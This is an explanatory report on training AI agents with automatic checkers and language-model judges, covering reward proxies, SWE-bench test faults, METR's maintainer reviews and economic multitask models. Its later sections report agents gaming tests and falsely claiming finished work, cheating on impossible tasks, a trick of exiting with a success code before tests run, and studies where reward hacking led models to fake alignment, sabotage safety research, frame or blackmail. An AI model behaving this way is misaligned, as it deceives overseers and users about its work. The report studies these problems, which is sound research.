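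They also found that one way developers might test a part of such a combination can mislead them. Suppose a checker judges perfectly whether the reply names the right apartment, and the developer measures how often it scores a successful attempt above a failed one, counting ties as half. Some failed attempts may name the right apartment and fail only because the reply is unreadable, so the checker scores them the same as successful ones. If these make up a share *q* of the failures, the checker's result is (1 − *q*) × 1 + *q* × ½ = 1 − *q*/2. Early in training, *q* might be 0.2 and the result 0.90. Once the agent almost always finds the right apartment, *q* might be 0.97 and the result 0.515, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing, even though the checker still makes no errors.

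A developer who sees this may replace a good checker, or retrain a good judge on the agent's recent attempts, which contain almost no wrong apartments. Cieślak and Łubiński recommend testing each part on the failures it is meant to catch and keeping old examples of those failures for retraining.

Arunkumar and colleagues provide a direct comparison of several rewards on the same task, because they trained the same model on each of them and measured the true score every time. The model started at 0.731. Where there are two figures, they come from separate runs:

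| Source of the reward | True score after training |
|---|---|
| Program calculates the true score | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Language model picks out the cited features, program scores them | 0.865 |
| Program checks only that the decision is right | 0.714 |
| Program rewards relevant features, ignores irrelevant ones | 0.692 |
| Program checks that the cited features are sufficient | 0.667 and 0.639 |

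Rewards from a language model combined with a program worked about as well as rewards from the exact program, while the three cruder programs left the model being trained no better than it started, or worse. A judge can therefore be a better source of reward than a badly chosen checker. But the judge's task here was easy, because it only had to identify which features an explanation cited, and a program with access to the true answer did the rest. The result also comes from a single run.

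Another way to combine checkers and judges is to run a checker on a small sample of the work and use the results to correct the judge. Reddy and Karmakar trained a model to write code with GRPO, using a learned reward model that couldn't run the code. The reward kept rising while the share of tests the code passed fell by 90%. When they ran 10% of the programs and kept retraining the reward model on the results, the final true score was six times as high. Spending the same budget on labels from a language-model judge helped less. The correction has to happen in training, because when they gave a judge a list of its past mistakes, its scores became less accurate. This method needs some work that a program can check, so it suits tasks with slow or expensive tests better than tasks that depend on taste or strategy.

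### Which obstacles a judge removes

Judges are most useful when checking would take too much reading. A judge can compare a thousand citations with their sources, or check a thousand replies for a missing rent, and people would mostly agree with a competent verdict. The judge has the evidence it needs, and a developer can test it on examples with known answers. Weak judges still produced a real improvement in Mahmoud's medical model, so an imperfect judge can be worth using, provided that someone notices when the improvement stops.

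A language-model judge always produces a score, but other obstacles remain. It can rate the bison and broccoli diet today, but only by predicting what the diet will do. It can choose which employee to promote without information about who calmed the client. If two therapists disagree, it can apply one therapist's criteria consistently, just as a judge of fiction can be trained to match one critic's taste. In each case, the task enters the training set with a score, so it no longer appears to be missing.

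Testing the judge first would reveal some of these problems. Arunkumar and colleagues gave their judge pairs of explanations whose true scores they knew. It preferred the worse one only about 9% of the time, which correctly suggested that training on its scores would be safe. But the test needs examples with known scores, which a developer usually won't have for a business strategy or a research plan.

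## Do checkers select for what is checkable rather than what matters?

A business strategy has no known score to test a judge against, but a software change usually has to meet two standards. It has to pass the project's tests, which show whether it works, and the project's maintainers have to accept it. Checkers work best on software, so any gap between the two standards is likely to be wider in work that is harder to test.

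### Patches that pass the tests

*Research Update*, published in 2025 by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, describes a first, small comparison. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers then read 15 of its patches (proposed code changes), including four that had passed, and judged that none could be added to the projects as written. The passing patches needed about 26 more minutes of work on average, mostly on missing tests, documentation and formatting.

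In March 2026, METR published a larger study that used real maintainers and tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of 500 real software issues. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches for 95 issues. The patches came from GPT-5 and four versions of Claude, released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Of these, 265 patches had passed the tests, and METR included the other 31 to see whether the tests were rejecting good work. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a patch.

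Maintainers can be inconsistent or strict, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a rate of 34% gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, compared with 35 points before. These gaps imply that roughly 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests, while maintainers would have accepted roughly 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR summarizes the result as maintainers rejecting about half of the patches that pass.

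Maintainers also estimated how close each patch was to being acceptable. The gap was about the same when METR counted every patch that was at least 80% of the way there, so the result doesn't seem to depend on a few fussy reviewers blocking nearly finished work.

Maintainers rejected some patches mainly because they didn't fix the issue, had bugs, or broke something else in the project. These are ordinary false passes, since the tests were supposed to catch such faults. They rejected other patches that worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests weren't written to measure.

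The mix of failures changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to do what the issue required. Claude 4 Opus got few additional patches accepted, although many of its failures were now due only to poor code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5 had 61 passing patches and Claude 4 Opus had 60, but the quality of GPT-5's code was substantially worse.

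METR also found weak evidence that the gap was growing. The adjusted acceptance rate rose about 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test pass rate, with a standard error of 5.5. The difference falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, if the comparison includes only models that were the best available when they came out, and it doesn't hold for scikit-learn.

METR doesn't claim that the models in its study were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after a review. Better prompting might fix many of the problems, and newer models may do better. The maintainers worked on old issues without their usual automatic checks and may have recognised some of the human patches, but METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models.

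### Good patches that fail

The tests also make the opposite mistake. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 benchmark problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or the description for 59.4% of the problems.

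In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests accepted only solutions written in a particular way. One task is to change pylint, a program that looks for faults in Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that wasn't in the description. The description of a task for the mathematics library SymPy covers one fault in a function, but the tests come from a change that fixed three.

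These faults affect about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the benchmark. METR found them much less often, with maintainers willing to accept a failing patch on only one of the 27 issues it checked. But METR's sample was small, and OpenAI deliberately examined the problems that models often failed. A test can also be too strict even if it rejected none of the patches METR sampled.

A model can pass a test that requires a name the task doesn't state by remembering the original solution. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks its engineers considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`. The model's reasoning included the detail that this parameter may have been added in about version 4.1 of the software, which it had apparently learned from the release notes during training. On such tasks, the benchmark favours models that have seen the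 answer over models that are better at programming.

OpenAI switched to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and recommended it to other developers. Within eight months, the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then withdrew the recommendation, after an audit suggested that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. Many tests were too strict, but some were so lenient that incomplete solutions passed. The agent-assisted review found overly lenient tests in 4.1% of all tasks, and the engineers found them in 9.4%.

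People wrote most of these tests to check one particular change, not to judge every possible solution. A generated test could in principle do better, because it can be written for that purpose. But *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, cites an audit in which a language model wrote new tests to close loopholes in old ones. In 61.9% of cases, the new tests were defective and rejected the known correct solution. The audit also shows why someone might want stricter tests, since an attacker with repeated attempts found an incorrect patch that passed on 28.5% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks sampled.

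### Did training cause the gap?

None of this shows that training on tests made the models worse at anything. A model might write clumsy code because its pretraining data contained a lot of it, or because it lacks information about a project's conventions. METR suggested in 2025 that training with automatic scores might make models better at work that a program can score than at other work. But it had measured only one model and had no differently trained version to compare it with.

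A direct test would start with several copies of one model and train them on the same issues, with the same algorithm and budget. One copy would be rewarded only for passing the tests, and another for passing them with code that maintainers like. Maintainers would then review patches from both copies, and from the original model, without knowing which was which. There are several possible results:

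- If the passing patches of the copy trained on tests became worse than the original model's, the reward would have damaged code quality.
- If they stayed the same while the other copy's improved, the reward would have neglected quality without damaging it.
- If both copies improved equally, leaving quality out of the reward would have done no harm.

Nobody seems to have studied what training on faulty checkers does to an agent. Gupta and Joshi searched for work published up to September 2026 and found audits of the checkers that agents face, but no studies of this effect. Of the 46 studies they found that train a model, 44 use a model from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks are mathematical.

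Those simpler experiments suggest that the kind of mistake the checker makes matters a great deal. In one, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of mathematics questions, and the model still reached 72.0% on a standard test, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were right. In another, the checker wrongly accepted answers with the trigger "python". The model learned to produce the trigger, and its true accuracy was 0.6% instead of 85.6%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it.

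In a milder case, a set of programming tests accepted some wrong programs, which raised the training reward by about 8 points but left the model's accuracy on new problems almost unchanged. The model got credit for those programs without learning to write more of them.

Clumsy code is probably closer to this milder case than to the "python" trigger. Training would favour clumsy code only if it made passing easier. For example, adding a special rule for each input that causes an error might be easier for an agent than finding the fault behind all of them.

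### Paying for one duty out of two

Economists studied a similar problem decades before today's language models. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test.

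One of the paper's models is about a contractor renovating a house. He can spend time on finishing punctually, which the homeowner can measure, or on care and courtesy, which she can't. He finds an hour of either equally burdensome. He will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage, and she can add a bonus for finishing on time. The model assumes that the job is worthless to her if he takes no care, however punctual he is.

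If she offers even a small bonus for punctuality, every hour he spends on care is an hour in which he could have earned more, so he spends none and the job is worth nothing. If she offers no bonus, he gains nothing by favouring either duty and is willing to divide his time as she asks. The best bonus is therefore zero, even though she can measure punctuality and he would respond strongly to being paid for it.

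*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) relates the design of rewards for AI to this branch of economics. The comparison works even though a model has no motive to earn a bonus, because training can still shift its behavior from care to punctuality.

The closest equivalent of the fixed wage would be not to train on the checker, which leaves the model with whatever habits it learned from pretraining and examples. Few developers would accept this, because verifiable rewards have improved models' mathematics and programming so much. The comparison is also weaker because the contractor has limited hours, while it is less obvious what a model has to give up to write cleaner code. It may have a limit on steps or answer length, and a small model may have limited capacity to learn. But sometimes the same solution is both correct and clean, so there is no tradeoff.

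### Ten units of effort

When checkable and uncheckable qualities do compete, a checker can help for a long time before it does harm. Suppose the value of a piece of work is its checkable quality multiplied by its uncheckable quality. Each point of either quality takes one unit of effort, and the agent has ten units. The proxy reward is the checkable quality alone, because that is all the checker measures.

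| Checkable quality | Uncheckable quality | Effort used | Proxy reward | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 8 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 16 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

At first, the agent uses only four of its ten units of effort. Training teaches it to put the other six into the checkable quality, and the value of its work rises from 4 to 16. After that, the agent can raise the proxy only by taking effort away from the uncheckable quality. When it does, the proxy rises from 8 to 10 and the value falls to zero. A developer who watches only the proxy sees both changes as improvements, with the second smaller than the first.

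The agent would get the highest value, 5 × 5 = 25, by dividing its effort equally. It never reaches that split, because the proxy would have to fall from 8 to 5. So even when training has raised the value as far as it will, optimizing for the checker has already moved the agent away from the best result.

Much of this depends on multiplying the two qualities. If value were their sum, it would go from 4 to 10 and stay there. Multiplication suits work that needs both qualities, such as medical advice that has to be correct and understandable, but addition is a better fit when one quality can make up for the other.

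Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a more general version in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. People care about several features of the world, but the reward covers only some of them, and resources are too limited to increase every feature forever. The paper shows that if the agent's optimisation settles anywhere, it settles with every omitted feature at its minimum. Otherwise, the agent could get a higher reward by giving up a little of an omitted feature and using the freed resources to increase a rewarded one, so it would not have settled.

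Their example is a website that recommends content. It has four features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and limited resources mean their squares can't add up to more than 100. The reward covers only revenue and engagement quality.

Suppose the site starts with the two rewarded features at 1 each and the two others at 7 each, which uses all the resources (1 + 1 + 49 + 49 = 100). The proxy is 2 and the total value is 16. If the agent moves resources until all four features are at 5, the proxy rises to 10 and the total value to its maximum of 20. If it continues until the omitted features reach zero, the rewarded ones are at about 7.1 each. The proxy and the total value are then both 14.1, so the total value is lower than the 16 it started at. This happens even though the total value is a simple sum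 of the features, because each further point of a rewarded feature takes more resources than the last.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show when the loss can grow without limit. Broadly, changing the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, and at least one omitted feature must be able to fall very low. The second condition is important in practice. If the uncheckable quality in the table could never fall below 1, training would end at 9 and 1, with a value of 9, which is worse than 16 but better than the original 4.

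Software may have a minimum of this kind. An agent that works on the same program for weeks has to read its own code, so very confusing code would eventually make it fail the tests, but this doesn't apply to an agent that writes one patch and never sees the project again. The theorem also describes where optimising the proxy leads if it continues to the end, whereas training usually stops well before then, and some recipes penalise drifting from the starting model.

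They also suggest changing the reward along the way. When the agent is at 8 on the checkable quality and 2 on the uncheckable one, another point of the uncheckable quality would add 8 to the value, and another point of the checkable one only 2, so the reward should switch to the uncheckable quality. They prove that repeatedly switching to the neglected quality brings steady improvement, as long as the agent wastes nothing and doesn't move too far between changes. Developers can't reward a quality they can't measure, but they could at least have people review some of the work from time to time, and stop if they notice that quality falling.

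### Tasks, rewards and releases

The contractor and the website are examples of what happens within a job, but developers also favour checkable work before and after training.

Selection for what is checkable begins with the choice of tasks. Zhang and colleagues note that studies of training with verifiable rewards systematically overlook creative writing and subjective questions, and the pipelines that generate tasks filter out similar work. This leaves the agent without practice at the missing tasks, but unlike the bonus, it doesn't take effort away from a quality that can't be checked.

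Evaluation designers also choose tasks that can be checked. For its 2025 comparison, METR used only issues whose original solution came with tests, and it warns that these may be more clearly defined than ordinary issues. SWE-bench Verified also consists of issues with tests. Therefore, even METR's figures for how many patches people would accept come from the part of software work that is easiest to check.

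The reward then determines which qualities count within a task. The economists' model fits best here, because the agent can neglect the qualities that aren't rewarded. A developer could fix the choice of tasks and still have this problem. For example, adding thousands of requests for advice would do little good if each reply were rewarded only for mentioning the right keywords.

Developers then choose which model to release. Suppose one candidate passes 82% of the tests, and maintainers would accept 60% of its passing patches. Another passes 78%, and they would accept 75% of those. The first scores higher, but the second produces more acceptable work (about 59% of attempts, against 49%). A developer that releases the first has selected for passing tests, even if neither model was trained on them.

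GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus had almost the same number of passing patches in METR's study, so their test scores did not reflect the difference in code quality. OpenAI says that SWE-bench Verified had become a standard part of new model announcements, and that the company also used such results to track how capable its models were becoming.

But a benchmark score is only one thing companies consider, and customers who dislike a model's code can use another model. Choosing which model to release is also the easiest of these problems to fix. A developer has only a few candidates to compare, so it can have people review a few hundred patches, as METR did, but not the hundreds of thousands of attempts in a training run. OpenAI's response to the faulty benchmarks included human review through GDPval, in which experts write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the results.

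### Do skills carry over?

The best argument against this concern is that practice on checkable tasks may also improve performance on tasks that can't be checked. A model that learns to reason carefully about mathematics may also give better advice, even if nobody rewards the advice. If so, a training set full of checkable tasks could be a reasonable way to teach skills that no checker measures.

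Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for this in a more general version of their model. For a worker who doesn't mind risk, the best bonus for the measured duty is

*B*₁ − *B*₂ × *C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂.

*B*₁ is the value of a little more measured work, and *B*₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured work. *C*₁₂ is how much harder the measured work makes it to do more of the unmeasured work, and *C*₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured work gets harder as the worker does more of it. Suppose *B*₁, *B*₂ and *C*₂₂ are all 1. If the two kinds of work compete, so that *C*₁₂ is 0.5, the best bonus is 0.5. If they have no effect on each other, it is 1. If doing one makes the other easier, so that *C*₁₂ is −0.5, the best bonus is 1.5, and rewarding only the measured work makes more sense than it would if that were the worker's only job.

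In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models are like this with an experiment that separates the choice of tasks from the choice of reward. They trained copies of one small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts each. The prompts were competition mathematics, questions from many subjects with known answers, or open-ended requests from chats. The reward came either from comparing the response with the known answer or from a reward model's score.

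They then tested each copy on AlpacaEval, a set of general requests where a language-model judge compares the answers with those of a fixed reference model. A copy's score is the percentage of comparisons it won, adjusted for answer length. The untrained model scored 4.3%.

| Training prompts | Reward from the known answer | Reward from the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 29.9 | 34.3 |
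| Questions from many subjects | 35.1 | 47.8 |
| Open-ended chat | – | 61.2 |

Skills carried over. Training only on mathematics with a checker raised the score from 4.3 to 29.9, and from 26.5 to 64.2 on Arena-Hard, a harder set of requests. The training also helped with programming, although the prompts contained almost none. In this experiment, at least, practice on checkable tasks didn't make the model worse at conversation.

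Training on mathematics with a checker helped much less than training on conversation with a reward model. It produced about 45% as much improvement on AlpacaEval and about 71% as much on Arena-Hard. More checkable data doesn't seem to close the gap. Another model, trained from the same starting point on 46 times as many questions with known answers, scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval.

The table also shows that the reward matters more for some tasks than for others. On mathematics, replacing the checker with the reward model added only 4.4 points, presumably because two correct solutions to a competition problem don't differ much in ways a reader cares about. On questions from many subjects, the same change added 12.7. Keeping the reward model and changing the prompts from mathematics to chat added 26.9. For this small model, leaving open-ended tasks out of training lowered the score more than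 using the checker instead of the reward model on mathematics.

Skills also carried over in the other direction, from chat to mathematics. The model trained on chat, without known answers, scored 79.2 on MATH500, a standard set of mathematics problems. The model trained on mathematics with a checker scored 79.8, and did slightly better on the hardest problems. This weakens the argument that developers should rely on checkable tasks because the benefits spread to other tasks, since the benefits of open-ended tasks spread at least as well.

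The comparison favours the reward model somewhat. It was trained to predict people's preferences, and the benchmarks use a language model to judge which answer is better, so both may reward the same superficial habits. On a version of Arena-Hard that corrects for length and formatting, training on chat still scored 77.0 and training on mathematics 62.8, so those two factors don't explain the whole gap. But no human readers judged the answers. The untrained model was also very bad at conversation, and some of the improvement from mathematics may have come from simply learning to give a complete answer. A model that already converses well might gain much less.

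In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) looked at over 20 models and found that many that had improved at mathematics had not improved at other tasks. They then trained copies of a 14-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics problems in different ways. Reinforcement learning with a checker raised the model's average score from 45.7 to 53.2 on four tests that need little reasoning. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's correct solutions lowered that average to 29.0 or 21.1, depending on the style of the solutions.

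This matters for generated tasks because several of the pipelines fine-tune agents on attempts that passed a checker. Their tasks are more varied than mathematics problems, so the damage may be smaller, but the result is still a reason to test a fine-tuned agent on unrelated work. A faulty checker can cause similar damage in reinforcement learning. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which checker errors reduced a small model's score on a separate set of science questions from 73.9 to 43.9.

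Huan's four tests are also less open-ended than they sound, since a program can score all of them. They cover answering questions about a passage or conversation, common sense about time, following explicit instructions, and recognising invented facts. Most of the improvement came from the questions about conversations, where the score rose from 10.0 to 28.2. The score for following instructions, which is probably the closest of the four to everyday writing, rose only from 69.2 to 70.0.

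METR's patches offer some indirect support for the view that skills carry over. Maintainers accepted more patches from later models, and the improvement from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet was mostly in code quality, which the benchmark's tests don't measure. That would be surprising if training on tests had been steadily making models worse at everything else. But METR doesn't know how the companies trained these models, and the companies may have rewarded clean code directly.

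Developers can train a model on both checkable and uncheckable tasks. Yin and colleagues trained one copy of their model on half mathematics and half chat, with a reward model scoring everything. It scored 78.6 on MATH500 and 54.0 on AlpacaEval. A second copy, trained with a checker scoring the mathematics half instead, scored 81.0 on MATH500 and 46.5 on AlpacaEval. This looks like a trade-off in which using the checker slightly improved mathematics but made chat worse. But the two copies did equally well on Arena-Hard, so the loss may be specific to AlpacaEval.

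None of these experiments tests the work that is hardest to check. AlpacaEval contains requests for writing and advice, but a judge scores each answer as soon as the model has written it. Nobody in either study followed the advice, read a whole story or waited to see how a decision turned out. A simple next step would be to train a model only on software tests, then have people compare its stories and advice with the original model's, without knowing which model wrote which.

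## What does this imply for how agents behave?

An agent trained mostly on checkable work may be weaker, or lazier, on work that nobody checks. It may also learn to make unfinished work look finished. Most seriously, a habit of cheating checkers may spread into misconduct unrelated to the task, such as blackmail or sabotage. Each claim needs its own evidence, because an agent that writes a sloppy essay may not be hiding anything, and one that hides a failed test may not be willing to sabotage its developer.

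### Less effort on hard-to-check work

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gives the most detailed account of the first two problems in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026). He draws mostly on his own work with two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He found that they barely seemed to try on conceptual and writing tasks, where a program can't help evaluate the result. On large projects with loose specifications, Opus 4.5 regularly stopped before finishing. It tended to skip the parts it was more likely to get wrong and that a program couldn't easily check.

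An agent that stops early may be unable to finish the task, or it may just not be putting in the effort. Greenblatt's attempts to fix the problem suggest that lack of effort was at least part of the cause. When he asked Opus 4.5 whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically said at once that it hadn't. It finished more of the work when he gave it a checklist, had a second agent review the result, and used a program that wouldn't let it stop until it declared that it had gone through the whole list. It sometimes made that declaration falsely.

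A lack of checks may not be the only reason agents stop early. Opus 4.5 often stopped shortly before it filled its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. If training penalises long attempts, or fails those that exceed the context window, an agent learns to stop early on any long task, whether or not the task can be checked.

The claim that agents only fall behind on uncheckable work is easier to defend than the claim that they lose skills they once had, which none of this implies. Yin and colleagues found that mathematics training carried over well to conversation.

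### Making work look finished

Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to an asynchronous design so it could respond to interruptions while working. The agent wrote asynchronous versions of most of the functions, but the program still used the old ones. The existing tests all passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its summary, the agent called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for backward compatibility. It acknowledged that it hadn't done the conversion, but only when Greenblatt asked directly.

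He describes many similar cases. An agent ran a script to set up some new machines, got error messages, and reported that the task was done. Another merged several solutions to a problem and summarised them for him without mentioning that one got its high score by blatantly cheating, although it said so as soon as he asked.

Greenblatt calls this tendency *apparent-success-seeking*. Across many kinds of task, the agent tries to appear to have done well, possibly at the expense of other aims. He suspects this comes from a jumble of habits that happened to score well in training, along with something like motivated reasoning. He doesn't think the agent is carrying out a plan or sabotaging the work on purpose.

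His explanation is that training rewards these habits when the grader can't check the work properly. Suppose a task has ten parts, a judge gives a point for each, and the agent has finished eight. If the agent reports that two parts are missing, it scores 8. If it lists the eight finished parts with tick marks and doesn't mention the other two, and the judge notices each omission only a quarter of the time, it scores 8 + 2 × 0.75 = 9.5 on average. Training would then favour the second report. The judges that Sun and colleagues tested relied more on an agent's own account than on the screenshots, so it's plausible that a judge would miss such omissions.

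But Greenblatt is inferring the cause from the behaviour, and he calls the idea speculative. He also says it is often hard to tell a bad habit from a lack of ability. An agent that doesn't mention a flaw in a dataset may not have noticed it.

Having another agent review the work helps, but less than one might expect. Reviewers often miss cheating unless they know which kind to look for, and even then a confident write-up sometimes misleads them. Greenblatt found that a reviewer's opinion of a project could correlate surprisingly poorly with actual progress, partly because runs with cheating accomplished less but looked better.

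This is one person's experience, and it isn't typical, because Greenblatt often gives agents very hard tasks and leaves them to work alone for a long time. He expects much less trouble when someone works closely with an agent on ordinary software. He found that Opus 4.6 left fewer tasks badly incomplete than Opus 4.5, mostly because its context window was five times as large. It also cheated more, well over half the time on some kinds of task, but he had also started giving it harder work.

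He puts the chance that these problems will be greatly reduced within a year at about 70%, and the chance that they will almost disappear at about 45%. Both forecasts are for tasks as hard for next year's agents as his were for Opus 4.6. He thinks similar behaviour will very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree, programs don't help, and checking the work isn't much easier than doing it. Such tasks include much of the alignment research the UK AI Security Institute worries about handing over to agents.

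### Cheating on impossible tasks

Developers measure something close to this by giving a model programming tasks that it can't complete honestly. The model has to report failure or cheat, so any pass is a cheat. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, a blog post, reproduces Anthropic's figures for how often its models tried to cheat:

| Model | No instruction about cheating | Instructed not to cheat |
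|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.0% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 27.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.0% | 12.5% |

Every figure is a multiple of 2.5%, which is consistent with 40 attempts per figure. If so, the differences in the first column could easily be chance, but the drop from 37.5% to 12.5% between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 probably isn't. Opus 4.7 seems to be much better at following an instruction not to cheat, but no less likely to cheat without one.

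Such instructions don't always work. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Mythos Preview, reports that the instruction lowered that model's rate of cheating on impossible tasks in graphical interfaces from 13.3% to 3.8%. But Opus 4.6 cheated more often with the instruction (31.6%) than without it (24.0%).

A false claim of success is closer to what Greenblatt describes. According to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding*, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, up from 7% for GPT-5.4. The 29% can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 45%, because the tasks were different and a model can try to cheat and still admit it.

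These rates also don't show how often a model cheats on tasks it could do honestly, though this does happen. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on software tasks more than any other publicly available model it had tested, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. METR's estimates of the model's time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated the cheating. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* says that in coding tasks, the model goes beyond what users intend more often than GPT-5.5 does. Forkast describes an example from the card in which the model falsely stated in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation.

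Anthropic's own findings are more reassuring. It calls Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on its automatic audit. When it monitored the model's use inside the company, the model tried to get around restrictions or gain illegitimate access in fewer than 0.01% of responses, always to finish the user's task. But most of the monitored requests probably gave the model no reason to break a rule. An agent can also oversell its work without doing either of these things, so the low rate doesn't rule out the behaviour Greenblatt saw. He notes that Anthropic had described Opus 4.5 and 4.6 as well aligned too. The difference between his findings and Anthropic's may come partly from his unusual tasks and partly from Anthropic improving results on the measures it already has.

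### From cheating to wider misconduct

Training a model to do one bad thing can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. In the first well-known example, models that learned to write insecure code also gave dangerous advice and praised Nazis. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, November 2025) reported that learning to cheat checkers could have the same effect.

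Researchers first made sure that a model knew how to cheat, either by describing the tricks in its instructions or by training it on synthetic articles and blog posts about them. One trick was to end the program with a code that signals success before any test could run. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training process in which the tricks worked. The models that learned to cheat also pretended to share their developers' aims, sabotaged safety research and cooperated with malicious users.

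*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard safety training on conversations removed the misconduct from chat-like tests in Anthropic's study, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent.

Others have since tried to reproduce the result with open models. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained four models at the UK AI Security Institute. Most learned to cheat, but misconduct beyond cheating was inconsistent. In one test, a trading assistant learns that the firm will expand the assistant's role if one more human manager is found to have broken the rules, and it has the chance to frame somebody. One model framed somebody in 65% of attempts. Its misconduct rate averaged only 12.8% over six tests, and most of that came from this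 one test. The largest of the four models showed little or no increase in misconduct.

Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found almost no wider misconduct. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a varied set of programming tasks with loopholes. Both models learned to cheat often, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning first. They showed almost no misconduct on the six tests from Anthropic's study, apart from one test that Kimi sometimes failed before training too. In some training, a model was told that cheating would be terrible, so it had to disobey to cheat, but even this didn't make it misbehave elsewhere.

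Yudelson and Ivanov think their models learned specific tricks rather than a general disposition to cheat. The models cheated more on some new tasks, mostly ones that resembled their training, but often missed obvious loopholes in others. The researchers caution that their training may have been too weak and that nearly all the tasks were about software.

The most recent replication did find the effect. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) gave 103 programming problems to Llama 3.3 70B. The tests were incorrect, so the model could pass only by cheating, and its instructions described the tricks. By the end, the runs that learned to cheat did so nearly every time. They were clearly more misaligned than the runs that didn't learn to cheat, on a combination of an automatic audit and two tests that tempt the model to frame a colleague or blackmail someone.

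The models that developed wider misconduct had all learned about the tricks from their researchers, while Yudelson and Ivanov's models discovered them on their own. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that synthetic articles about reward hacking may lead a model to treat it as a trait and associate it with a malicious character. If so, ordinary training on faulty checkers may do less harm than Anthropic's experiment suggests. But the models and tasks also differed, and ordinary pretraining data now contains plenty of real articles about reward hacking.

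The effect may also be less common than published results suggest. In a comment on *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, one reader says that several earlier attempts failed and were never published. Another comment cites an OpenAI experiment that found no wider misconduct on some of the same tests. But the model in that experiment rarely succeeded in cheating, so the result is weak evidence of what successful cheating would do.

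### Giving permission to cheat

*Inoculation prompting* is meant to keep cheating during training from leading to wider misconduct. Developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable on these tasks, then remove the instruction before using the model. The idea is that cheating against its developers' wishes teaches a model to ignore those wishes more generally, and that giving it permission to cheat prevents this.

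According to Dubiński and colleagues, this cut the misconduct in Anthropic's study by 75–90%, and Anthropic has started using the method to train Claude. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, models that had permission to cheat ended up about as well behaved as models that never learned to cheat. The UK AI Security Institute's results were less clear. Some of its highest rates of misconduct came from models with permission to cheat, but Golechha and colleagues agreed in a later discussion that the rates were too low and too uncertain to show much about the method.

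Inoculation can also limit the cheating itself. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models cheated nearly 100% of the time while an instruction in training pointed to the loophole. After the researchers removed that instruction, the models almost never cheated.

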